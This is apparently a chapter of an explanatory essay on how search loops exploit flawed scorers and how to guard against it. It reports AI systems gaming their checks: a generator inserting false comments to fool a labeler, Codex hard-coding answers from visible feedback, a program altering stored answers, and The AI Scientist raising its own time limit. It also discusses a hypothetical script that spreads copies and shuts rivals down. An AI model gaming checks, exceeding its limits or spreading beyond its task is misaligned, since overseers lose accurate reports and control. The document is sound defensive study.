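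Shin's scorer also lacked a constraint. The written instructions told the agent not to combine the original method with others, though they also encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. The scorer measured only forecast errors, so it did not penalize the agent for drifting from the original method. Run 2 ended with a different method that ranked the forecasters and corrected their bias, and it did best on the new data. Run 3 stayed closest to the original method and did worst. Testing on new data would therefore not have revealed the drift, which Shin found by reading the log of every version tried.

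A common way to guard against versions that win by luck is to require a larger improvement the more versions a search has tried. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), on automated strategy discovery, points out that once this correction is part of the search loop, the search can optimize against it too. For instance, if the required improvement depends on how much the scores of past versions vary, the search could lower it by submitting many near-identical versions.

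### Persuading a judge

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. One concerns ACES, a system for generating varied Python programming puzzles. A language model wrote each puzzle and its solution, and a program checked that the solution worked. A second language model, the labeler, then read the code and listed which of ten skills, such as dynamic programming, the puzzle required. The system filed the puzzle in an archive with a slot for every combination of skills, and was designed to fill as many slots as possible.

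The generator began to put a comment at the top of its code listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal and string manipulation, when the code was a simple script that used neither. The labeler copied the skills from the comment, so most of the archive's slots filled up and it appeared to hold a great variety of sophisticated puzzles. The developers discovered this while testing a version that started from only three puzzles, and they fixed it by showing the labeler the code without the comments.

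Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying, but the loop can produce this result without any intent to deceive. The prompt named the skills the puzzle should have, so a language model would naturally write a comment that repeated them. With an accurate comment, a simple script would have gone into the slot for simple scripts, which was probably already full. The false comment put it in an empty slot, which counted as progress.

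Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a chat model give unsafe answers, is a less clear-cut case. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates in an archive. Some of these prompts did make the chat model give unsafe answers, but others led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe, which filled the archive with attacks that didn't work. The developers switched to a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. The prompts contained no arguments for a high score, so the failure is closer to the gibberish that fools reward models than to the false comments in ACES.

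The labeler in ACES could do without the comments because the code alone determines which skills a puzzle needs. The same repair doesn't work for a judge that grades essays or research reports, because the judge has to read the sentences that might mislead it.

### How much the generator contributes

Random changes are enough to find a loophole. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second. The algorithm altered connections between real components and scored each circuit on whether it produced any signal, how close the signal was to the target frequency, and how steady it was over two milliseconds. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby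 computers.

Blind search can produce something that looks like deception, even when nothing in the system could understand what a test is. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues were evolving small computer programs that copied themselves, and wanted to prevent them from copying faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

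The deleted characters in the cache-eviction program may have been an accident of the same kind. The long run used a model with about 32 billion parameters that wrote its edits without reasoning first. If one edit in 1,000 contains this slip, a run of 500 edits has a 39% chance of including it and a run of 1,500 has a 78% chance. One such edit is enough, because it earns the highest score so far.

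Some exploits are harder to explain as mistakes. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that a program had found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. Novikov describes the models of that time as very simple. A search draws about a million samples, so it can turn up a trick that the model writes only once in a million attempts. Even this exploit therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the scorer.

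The clearest evidence that the generator matters comes from running two generators in the same loop. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, on a task from a real product. The agents' programs had to identify which verses of the Quran appeared in error-filled transcripts of recitations and split each transcript by verse. The score added up the errors, so lower was better. Each agent had three runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour.

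Codex's average score was 0.007 and Claude's was 0.078. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, mostly as answers to particular transcripts, while Claude's contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the answer key, which lost points on two rows with inconsistent labels.

Chance can't explain how one Codex run found 39 correct verse numbers in 30 experiments. The Quran has about 6,200 verses, so a search that guessed at random and kept each correct guess would need about 240,000 tries to find that many. Codex didn't have to guess, because the failure reports showed the expected answers. Its use of them shows that it could read and apply the feedback, but not that it recognised this as cheating. The instructions told both agents to keep any change that improved the score, and Codex may have taken the score to be the task.

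In a second study, the researchers hid the expected answers, added a set of test transcripts that the agents couldn't see, told the agents it existed, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorizing stopped. Codex's programs did better than Claude's at identifying and splitting verses in the new transcripts, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, so Codex had been capable of a good general solution all along. The researchers made all four changes at once, so it's unclear which one stopped the memorizing.

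More capable generators may find more loopholes. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing experiments, more capable models more often wrote programs that exploited the scorer, though the comparison covers only one task and a few models. Oved and colleagues found no exploits on circle packing, but their generator only returned code. The agents in Ishibashi and colleagues' later system could also read and edit files, which may have given them more ways to cheat. It is also unclear why more capable models exploit the scorer more often. A better programmer writes more unusual programs that run without errors, and some of those will exploit the scorer whether or not the model intends it.

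A model can also propose a way around a limit on its first attempt, without any search selecting for it. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine learning experiments. When one experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, the model edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The edit may have been an obvious response to an error message, but no search loop had sampled many edits and kept this one.

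Final programs and scores don't show whether a model exploited a gap in the scorer knowingly or by accident, but a controlled experiment could help. An engineer could draw several thousand edits of the same starting program, without selecting any, and include the scorer's code in half of the prompts. The engineer would then count how many edits in each half exploit a known gap. Accidental exploits should be about equally common in both halves, while a model that uses the scorer's code should exploit the gap more often when it can see that code. A higher rate would show only that the model uses information about the scorer. Its written reasoning might be the only evidence of whether it recognised the exploit as unwanted.

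The source of an exploit matters most after someone repairs the scorer. If exploits come from rare slips by the generator, the repair may prevent more of them for thousands of rounds, but a generator that reads the scorer may propose a way around the repair in the next round.

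## Limiting the search and hardening the score

Fixing one loophole leaves the others in place, so an engineer also needs protection against exploits that nobody has found yet. The simplest protection is to search less. An engineer can also change what the score measures or make the scoring program harder to exploit. Nearly all of these protections reduce performance somewhat when the original score was sound.

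### Drawing at random from the top

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which takes any of the good options instead of the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the concern behind it with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

The engineer chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the generator's possible outputs by score and draws one at random from the top q, in proportion to the generator's own probabilities. With q = 1, this is an ordinary sample from the generator. As q shrinks, the result approaches the highest-scoring output the generator can write.

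Let p(y) be the generator's probability of writing y, and h(y) the harm that y does, which is never negative. The quantilizer gives zero probability to everything below the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. No output therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(y)/q) · h(y) = (1/q) · (the generator's expected harm)

This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. Suppose plain drafts cost a company an average of $2 each in complaints and lost customers. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 then costs it at most $200 per draft on average, and that much only if all the harm is in the top 1%. If a better draft brings in $300, the search pays for itself even in that worst case, but if it brings in $50, the guarantee isn't enough to justify the search.

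The quantilizer's bound is too weak to help when the generator is already risky. If 2% of plain drafts do harm, a factor of 100 gives a limit of 200%, which rules nothing out. The bound is also weak against rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss averages $1,000 per draft, so the same factor allows an expected loss of up to $100,000. The factors also multiply across steps, as in tree search, so an agent that quantilizes each of five actions with q = 1/10 can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely.

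Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much benefit an output can have that the score doesn't measure. Suppose 99% of outputs have an unscored benefit of 10 and 1% have an unscored loss of 990. The average is zero, so the generator looks harmless, but if the scorer ranks the bad 1% highest, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 returns only those.

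Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because the np bound limits its expected harm to n times the generator's. A quantilizer scores higher on average under the same limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that this is because, if no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the generator, the best policy gives the top outputs all the probability the limit allows and the rest none. With normally distributed scores and a limit of 100, the quantilizer averages 2.67 standard deviations above the generator's mean, and best-of-100 averages 2.51.

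Nobody can rank every possible output of a language model, but *Explained simply quantilizers* describes approximations. One is to estimate the score at the chosen percentile from a sample, then draw until an answer beats it. Another is to draw N answers and pick at random among the best few. If a program draws 10,000 answers and returns one of the top 100 at random, each answer drawn has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, so an output with probability p is returned with probability at most 100p. The dangerous dose that the generator recommends once in a million draws would reach users at most once in 10,000 answers, compared with about once in 100 under best-of-10,000. If the scorer is accurate, the average score falls from 3.85 standard deviations under best-of-10,000 to about 2.67.

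Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, ranked by the misleading score. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Quantilizers did better on every task than reinforcement learning on the score, which exploited the flawed score in all three. Imitating all the recordings is a fairer baseline, and only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task (q = 0.01) clearly beat it. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

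### Choosing the strength from labelled outputs

A quantilizer limits harm without knowing where the score fails. If an engineer can check the true quality of some outputs, the strength of the search can be fitted to the scorer's actual errors. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm named HedgeTune. It takes a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1, and looks for the n at which the true quality Q(u) of the winner stops rising:

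∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

Raising n above 100 shifts probability towards the top 1% of outputs by score, because the factor 1 + n · ln u is positive only for ranks u above e^(−1/n), which is about 0.99 when n = 100. This helps only while those outputs are better than the ones they displace. At the best temperature for soft best-of-n, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs that the search returns.

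Most of the labels should go to the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten from the top 1%, yet best-of-100 picks its winner from there 63% of the time. It is more efficient to score a large pool with the proxy, label mostly the highest scorers, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The engineer should also compare the chosen n with plain sampling and with the largest n available, since true quality can have more than one peak as n grows.

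Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the true scores could come from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. Labels from these sources are easy to get, but the tuned setting then protects only against errors that the proxy doesn't share with the model that produced the labels. When the labels are good, tuning reduces performance only slightly, because it leaves the search at full strength wherever the proxy is reliable.

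### When to stop repairing

In a loop that checks and repairs one answer, the strength of the search is the number of rounds. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) decide after each check whether to attempt another repair. Let b be the estimated probability that the current answer is right, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. The loop should stop once b reaches α/(α + β). Zhang's rule for when revision helps uses the same threshold, but applies it to a model's average accuracy instead of to each answer separately.

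The estimate of b, the probability that an answer is right, comes from asking an unreliable verifier about the same answer eight times. Suppose 70% of first answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. If it accepts an answer five times out of eight, Bayes' rule gives b = 73%. Among the repairers that Wu and colleagues measured, the value of b at which to stop repairing ranged from 29% to 95%. After the same five votes, it can therefore be right to stop with one repairer and continue with another, so no fixed number of rounds or votes suits both.

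The method must first estimate these rates from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, each with one answer from before a repair and one from after. The estimates fail when the verifier can barely tell right from wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore add a fallback that keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. The table gives the percentage of final answers on GSM8K that were correct. In the last three rows, the researchers made the repairs harmful by using a mismatched prompt.

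| Setting | No repair | Always five repairs | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs help, Qwen2.5 3B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Repairs harm, Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Repairs harm, Mistral 7B | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Repairs harm, Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 60.6 points, in the second row, is the stopping rule's gain over five forced repairs. Its gain over no repair was 2.2 points, which could be chance. With the Llama verifier, which accepted right answers only three points more often than wrong ones, the stopping rule lost 58 points and the fallback lost one. In the first row, where repairs work, caution lost 3 points with the stopping rule and 6.5 with the fallback.

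### Scoring unfamiliar outputs lower

Limiting the search treats every high score with equal suspicion. *Pessimistic scoring* instead lowers the scores that the scorer has least reason to be sure of. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the activations in one layer of a reward model, using ordinary answers from the generator. The network copies these activations well for the kind of answer it has seen and badly for strange ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The search then picks the answer with the highest

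score − λ · error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent when the search chose among 512 answers.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the last two sets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most ordinary answer worked best. Most of the gain there came from limiting the influence of a bad scorer. On GSM8K the two signals worked better together, and the penalty's best result was 82.6%. But tuning n could already have reached 79.3% with the reward model alone, so the penalty's gain is about three points rather than ten.

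With the best λ for each and 512 answers, the method reached 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% for an older method that copies a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward model itself. It also lowers the scores of correct answers that take an unusual route, which are the kind a search for new ideas is meant to find. It doesn't catch faults in the generator's usual answers, because those look familiar.

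### Several scorers, and cases the search never sees

An *ensemble* scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, usually by taking the average or the lowest score. Khalaf and colleagues write that earlier attempts to limit reward hacking with ensembles and similar methods had varying success. An ensemble can reduce reward hacking without removing it, because combining the scores doesn't correct errors that the models share.

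In the earlier example, true value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the search keeps the best of 100 drafts. The winner's true value averages 1.77 with one scorer, compared with 2.51 with a perfect scorer. If five scorers made independent errors, choosing by their average score would raise the winner's average true value to 2.29. But reward models often learn from the same human comparisons and start from similar base models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all the scorers, using five gives 1.98, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05.

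Taking the lowest score is stricter, since an exploit has to get a high score from every model. If each of five models independently overrates 1% of outputs, all five overrate only one output in 10 billion. But if all five learned to favor long answers, a long bad answer still passes. Taking the lowest score also rejects a good answer that any one model underrates, and either method multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of models.

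Like a learned scorer, a program that scores candidates by running them needs a separate check. If it always uses the same few tasks, the search can favor candidates that contain memorized answers, so some tasks should be kept out of the search. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve to ten research problems about making computer systems faster or cheaper. In one, the search wrote rules for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. When the scorer used a single pattern of availability, the winning rules did worse on new workloads, and using varied patterns reduced the loss. Cheng and colleagues also recommend a separate validation set and a penalty on program length, since memorized answers make a program longer.

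The results also depend on how much the generator learns about the test cases. On the same problem, feedback with only the total cost led to savings of 7.7%. Adding the five worst cases raised the savings to 13.0%, but a breakdown of every case lowered them to 10.2%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Held-out cases give an unbiased estimate of a candidate's performance only if nobody uses them to choose between candidates. If a team compares 20 finalists on the held-out set and ships the best, that set has become part of the search, and the team needs fresh cases for a new estimate. Setting aside 100 of 300 cases also makes the scores used in the search about 22% noisier, so the search is somewhat more likely to pick a candidate that scored well by chance.

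### Repairing the scoring program

A scoring program should be written to handle anything a candidate might return. Beck and colleagues rewrote their checks for Hill Sampling after candidates on the sets problem exploited the original ones. The new program accepts only a one-dimensional list of distinct, non-negative integers that includes 0. It rejects numbers so large that 64-bit arithmetic would overflow and produce a false result. It also recomputes the score from the list and rejects the candidate if the reported score differs.

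Tolerances need the same care, because records can be broken by tiny margins. The circle-packing check allows an error of 10⁻¹⁰ by default. A program could use this to enlarge every radius by half that amount, adding 1.3 billionths to the total, when the margin over the previous record was 7.5 billionths. Beck and colleagues set the allowance to zero for the record. Their check for the Erdős problem accepts a reported value within 0.0001 of the recomputed one, an allowance four times the margin by which Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve. A scorer with such an allowance should store the value it computed, not the one the candidate reported.

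Re-running the winning program helps show whether its score was luck. Hill Sampling stores the incumbent's first score and never runs it again, so a program with a lucky score stays the incumbent until another program matches that score. If 512 equally good programs have scores that vary at random, the top scorer looks about three standard deviations better than it is. Running it once more with new random numbers gives an unbiased estimate and adds 0.2% to the number of evaluations. Where scores are very noisy, Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several runs for every candidate. Noise can also make a search reject too many programs. In their network simulations, it led GEPA to reject 89–97% of proposals.

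The scorer can also overwrite parts of the candidate before running it. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. In every candidate, the scorer restores the official training and test data, the length of the test texts and the formula that measures errors. The search still found a program that finished in 172.7 seconds, when the record was 175.2. However, it can't discover a better error formula for training, because the scorer would replace it.

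### Restricting edits and inspecting candidates

Restoring protected code covers only the parts that someone thought to protect. Letting the generator edit only a marked region is safer. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the generator could rewrite the whole file, although they give no rates. In one full rewrite, the model deleted the variable that held a graphics processor's memory limit, and the program caught the error and continued without a limit. In another, the program skipped some of the data it was supposed to deliver and cut its costs by 90%. Software has to enforce the boundary, since the cache-eviction search broke one marked only by comments.

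Small edits also keep each program close to its parent, which makes radical redesigns less likely. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that the generator doesn't need to change. Restricted edits can't stop an exploit within the code the generator is allowed to edit. For example, a program for spreading work across processors achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of a model's components no weight, and the researchers had to require at least one working copy of each component.

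A separate inspector can look for exploits that no rule covers. Vesper, the agent system that Ishibashi and colleagues tested on circle packing, uses a second agent to read the code of each candidate that passes the scorer and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the check. Flagged programs can't become parents. With GPT-5.2-codex as the generator, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates, and 16.6% when agents could also consult a database of past attempts. With the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini, it flagged none.

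Without the inspector, the highest recorded score for the stronger model was over 10¹⁰. A range check would have caught that, because the circles can't cover more than the area of the square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. When the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best scores without inspection were equal to or higher than those with it. The paper concludes that inspection helped the stronger model, but its table of results doesn't support this. Inspection used tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates, and the average number of candidates per run fell from 452 to 338. There were only two runs per setting, and an exploit that produced a believable score would have passed the range check.

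An inspector is also a scorer, and the search can get past it by chance. Suppose it misses 5% of exploits. If 8% of the 340 candidates in a run are exploits, there are about 27 of them, and the chance that at least one gets through is 75%. That one may well become the parent chosen most often. Careful inspection, by a person if possible, is therefore best used on the few candidates that set a new record, especially those whose score jumps suddenly.

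### What a proof checker changes

All the scorers described so far make some errors, and a long enough search will find them. A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The best-known example is Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof step by step. In a search loop, the generator writes proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects each one.

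Suppose a generator proves a hard theorem once in a million attempts. If a scorer accepts every right proof but also one wrong proof in 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 accepted proofs are wrong, and more sampling doesn't improve that share. If the scorer accepts no wrong proofs, every accepted proof is right, however many attempts it took. Hard search is then safe for the property that the kernel checks, without a quantilizer or a tuned n, and drawing more samples only uses more computation.

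The remaining risk is that the statement being proved doesn't capture what the person wants. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and its proof is much easier to find. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers by convention never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a specification requires that a result minus its target be 0, a program that always returns results below the target passes. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true whatever it concludes, so proving it is useless. In each case the proof is valid, and harder search only makes the loop more likely to find one of these easy proofs.

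The scorer must also confirm that the candidate proved the theorem it was given. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which triggers a warning, and lets a file add its own axioms. A careful scorer compares the final statement with a stored copy, lists every axiom the proof depends on, and rechecks the proof in a separate process that hasn't run the candidate's code.

People should fix the statement before the search begins, because a generator that can reword it will drift towards versions that are easier to prove. They can test the statement by trying to prove that an obviously useless solution satisfies it, and someone other than its author should read it. This is slow, expert work, and for most goals, such as a persuasive letter or a fair summary, nobody knows how to write such a statement. Hill-climbing with a pass-or-fail verdict also requires someone to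 split the theorem into smaller ones that the loop can prove separately.

### A checklist before starting a search

1. Estimate how often the generator alone produces the worst output you can foresee, under the exact prompt that the search will use. Multiply by n, or by 1/q, and decide whether you could accept the result.
2. Find every property that a program can check definitely, and let those checks veto the learned score.
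3. Compute the score from the answer itself, in a process that the candidate can't alter. Reject wrong types, impossible values and incomplete work.
4. Have software, not comments or instructions, protect all the code outside the region that the generator may edit.
5. Set some cases aside, and don't use them to choose between candidates.
6. Check the true quality of a few hundred outputs, mostly high scorers, and set the strength of the search where quality peaks.
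7. In a repair loop, measure how often repairs break right answers, and keep the first draft as a candidate.
8. Run each new record again with fresh random numbers, and read its code or text, especially after a sudden jump.
9. If a statement or specification defines success, try to satisfy it with something useless.
10. Compare the final result with a single plain draw on the held-out cases. If the search doesn't win clearly, turn it off.

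## The dispute over where the danger lies

The protections in the last section aim to control the search, but people who accept the same mathematics disagree about where the main danger lies. Some blame strong optimization wherever it occurs. Others think the generator is harmless until someone pushes it too far, or blame any design that searches for whatever an evaluator rates highest. Still others think the outer loop matters little, because the strongest optimization happens inside the model or during its training. Experiments can settle parts of this dispute.

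### The paperclip script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, tells a story about a text predictor with no wants and no memory between requests. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

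To write the script, the model only has to know that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas may produce more paperclips than trying one. It needs no hidden motive. The owner in the story doesn't run the script, but the essayist imagines what could happen if he did. It might crash, or order far too many paperclips. Or one call to the model might suggest measuring the remaining time and passing that information to later calls. Another might write a new version of the parent script, because it can't edit the original. Copies could then spread across the owner's computers until one branch starts recording its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The essayist writes that "The agent doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system", since the underlying model is no cleverer than before.

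On this view, agency is a way to use power, not a source of it. A nuclear weapon is highly optimized and dangerous without being an agent, while a dog is an agent but isn't dangerous because of it. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend calling a different model. One commenter objected that measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision yields only a harmless number. The essayist replied that this is safe because the range of possible answers is so narrow, whereas a baseball optimized for speed without limit would end the world.

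The first version of the script runs every idea without scoring any, so the system begins to improve only when a branch starts to check results and select among them. Hill Sampling shows that a small model with fixed weights can improve a program a great deal when a reliable scorer checks each version. But when Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own mathematics without outside feedback, its accuracy fell. Copies of a model that rate one another's work would probably have the same trouble, unless they counted actual paperclips, which takes time. A researcher could test the story by running such a script on an isolated computer, with a goal whose results a program can count, and comparing it with independent attempts that use the same number of tokens. If the script's lead keeps growing as the tree of calls deepens, the story's central step is realistic.

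Another commenter objected to treating planning and acting as separate, because a real agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The commenter argued that a system that answers questions differs from an agent by about one line of code only in an idealised limit, and that "thinking about the limit will make you very confused about realistic situations". The essayist replied that the script requests each action when it needs one rather than carrying out a finished plan, and that being able to suggest a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes it.

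ARC Prize's results partly support both sides. In ARC-AGI-3, the model proposes moves and simple software passes them to the game, so the part that acts can be very simple. But GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when the software preserved the model's reasoning from move to move, which supports the objector's claim that the thinking has to continue while the system acts.

### Small errors under strong selection

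In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant gives a mathematical reason to worry about optimization. A standard normal draw exceeds 4 only about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost always does. Selecting the largest of many draws can therefore make a very unlikely outcome almost certain.

Strong search also magnifies tiny errors in the target. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the search picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, it picks the largest number 51% of the time and the smallest 49% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it picks the largest 93% of the time, and with a million, practically always. Changing the target to 0.501 hardly affects the odds with ten draws, but with a million, the search then practically always picks the smallest.

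Garrabrant concludes that experiments alone aren't enough for AI safety. They are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but distinguishing 99.99% from 100% requires mathematical precision. He wants the kind of deep understanding that engineers have of steam engines, though he doesn't demand certainty that a system is safe. Critics reply that people keep one another in check without understanding each other that deeply, and that developers may never need such understanding if they avoid building powerful optimizers that work against them.

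Evidence on reward models shows that the danger depends on the scorer as well as the number of draws. Heavy sampling ruined accuracy on BigBench-Hard in the tests by Yu and colleagues, but did almost no harm in those by Gui and colleagues. Garrabrant's argument shows that small errors can matter, but not which errors a particular scorer has.

Writers disagree about whether the danger comes from the optimization or from its target. *Optimization & AI Risk* gives the example of someone who asks a superintelligent genie for safety and ends up locked in a white room with soft walls. A footnote says the fault may lie in the badly specified goal, and suggests it is a bit of both. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory.

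A proof checker is the clearest evidence that the danger lies in the target, since even a very long search can't exploit it. But a flawed target can also be harmless until the search is extensive, as with the earlier scorer that had a rare but enormous fault. Because the flaw and the search amplify each other, an experiment has to vary both. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they selected answers with proxies of many sizes. Repeating the experiment with current models and human judges would show how much a better scorer postpones the decline in answer quality.

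### Goal agnosticism

The writer porby thinks that the danger comes mostly from what people do with a generator. In *FAQ*, porby calls a system *goal agnostic* if it meets two conditions:

- If someone samples its behaviour at random, the chance of getting a dangerously capable optimizer that pursues its own aims in the world and resists correction is negligible. Porby compares this chance to that of guessing a text from its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, which is about one in 10⁷⁷ per guess.
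- No accurate description of the system gives it unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its only preferences concern which output should follow which input.

Porby illustrates the need for both conditions with two imaginary programs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot writes whatever leads to the worst outcome. A box with a switch that selects one of them meets the second condition, because its behavior depends on the switch and so it has no unconditional preference about the world. It fails the first because one of the switch's two positions is DevilBot. A language model is more like a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

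Porby argues that training on prediction pushes models away from having goals of their own. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for keeping pieces carried over from chess to antichess, the model would predict badly and training would correct it. The more kinds of text a model has to predict, the fewer preferences can suit all of them. The model can still predict characters who have goals, as it must to play chess well, but those goals belong to the characters.

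The definition strongly limits the danger from best-of-n. If a dangerous output has a probability of one in 10⁷⁷ under a given prompt, the np bound puts the chance of drawing it in 10²⁰ samples at no more than one in 10⁵⁷. But the first condition covers only blind sampling, and porby says that it sets no minimum on how hard it must be to bring out a dangerous agent on purpose. Hill-climbing and prompt search change the prompt and keep the changes that raise the score. In the experiment by McKee-Reid and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gamed the task only when it could reflect on its failures. This doesn't refute porby, since gaming a checklist is far from being DevilBot, but it shows that a behaviour can be very rare under one prompt and much more common a few rounds later.

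Porby also expects people to avoid pushing that hard, because over-optimized systems are useless as well as dangerous. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot earns 100 points only for getting 100 units along a track. It may flop along the ground or exploit a bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. If it also earns points for moving like a person and for steady progress, it is more likely to learn to walk. Porby thinks companies will notice such failures early and prefer models that work out what the user means. Porby gives a similar answer to a version of the paperclip story in which someone asks for a very good recipe and gets a script that starts an agent. A capable model can infer that nobody asking for a recipe wants such a script, so producing it is an ordinary failure to understand the request.

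A reader objected that a company can benefit from bad behaviour. If a trading system breaks insider-trading laws and hides the evidence, other people are harmed. A company might also discover its mistake too late to undo it. Porby replied that such behaviour isn't trivial to reach, and that many small, visible failures should come first and make companies more careful, though this isn't guaranteed.

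There are cases on both sides. AdaEvolve's scheduler skipped nearly all its transactions, so anyone who checked could see it was useless. But the newsletter's false alarms would keep total clicks ahead of the honest alternative for more than two years. Over-optimization is visibly useless when the person paying for the system checks the true objective and is harmed if the system fails to meet it. Records of deployed search loops could test porby's prediction if they showed how long exploits survived and whether they harmed the operator or someone else.

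Porby concedes that a system built around a goal-agnostic part isn't necessarily goal agnostic itself, even if what was added is trivial. For example, a thermostat is agnostic about temperature until someone sets it to 72 degrees. So porby and the essayist agree that a harmless generator can drive a harmful loop, and differ mainly on how easily this happens. Researchers could measure how often a model, given ordinary requests, proposes to launch an agent that nobody asked for. Jones and colleagues' methods for forecasting rare behaviour would extend the estimate from thousands of requests to the number a deployed model receives.

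Porby, writing when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, estimated about a 70% chance that there are roughly goal-agnostic designs that could safely provide strongly superhuman abilities, but warned that heavy reinforcement learning with distant, infrequent rewards could undermine this goal agnosticism. The case is therefore weaker for models that have had much more of this training.

### An actor that hunts for its grader's mistakes

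Alex Turner, who proved the theorem on retargetable rules with Tadepalli, blames a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest rating. Such an actor is searching for the grader's mistakes, because a bad plan that the grader overrates counts as much as a good one.

Turner explains this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first he would behave the same either way. As he gets cleverer, a son who cares about her ratings notices that she unconsciously prefers plans that bring him near the gym teacher she has a crush on, so he spends more time there and less on his work. Eventually he finds a strange pattern of scribbles that would make her rating jump from 8 or 9 to 10 million. A son who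 cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a pattern.

Turner argues that a simpler goal doesn't fix the design, because a grader for planting flowers is as exploitable as one for human values if a superintelligent actor can consider every possible plan in the real world. Making the grader smarter along with the actor doesn't help either, because the actor also gets better at understanding the grader. Turner objects to a system whose aim is the rating itself, not to using ratings in training to give a model good aims.

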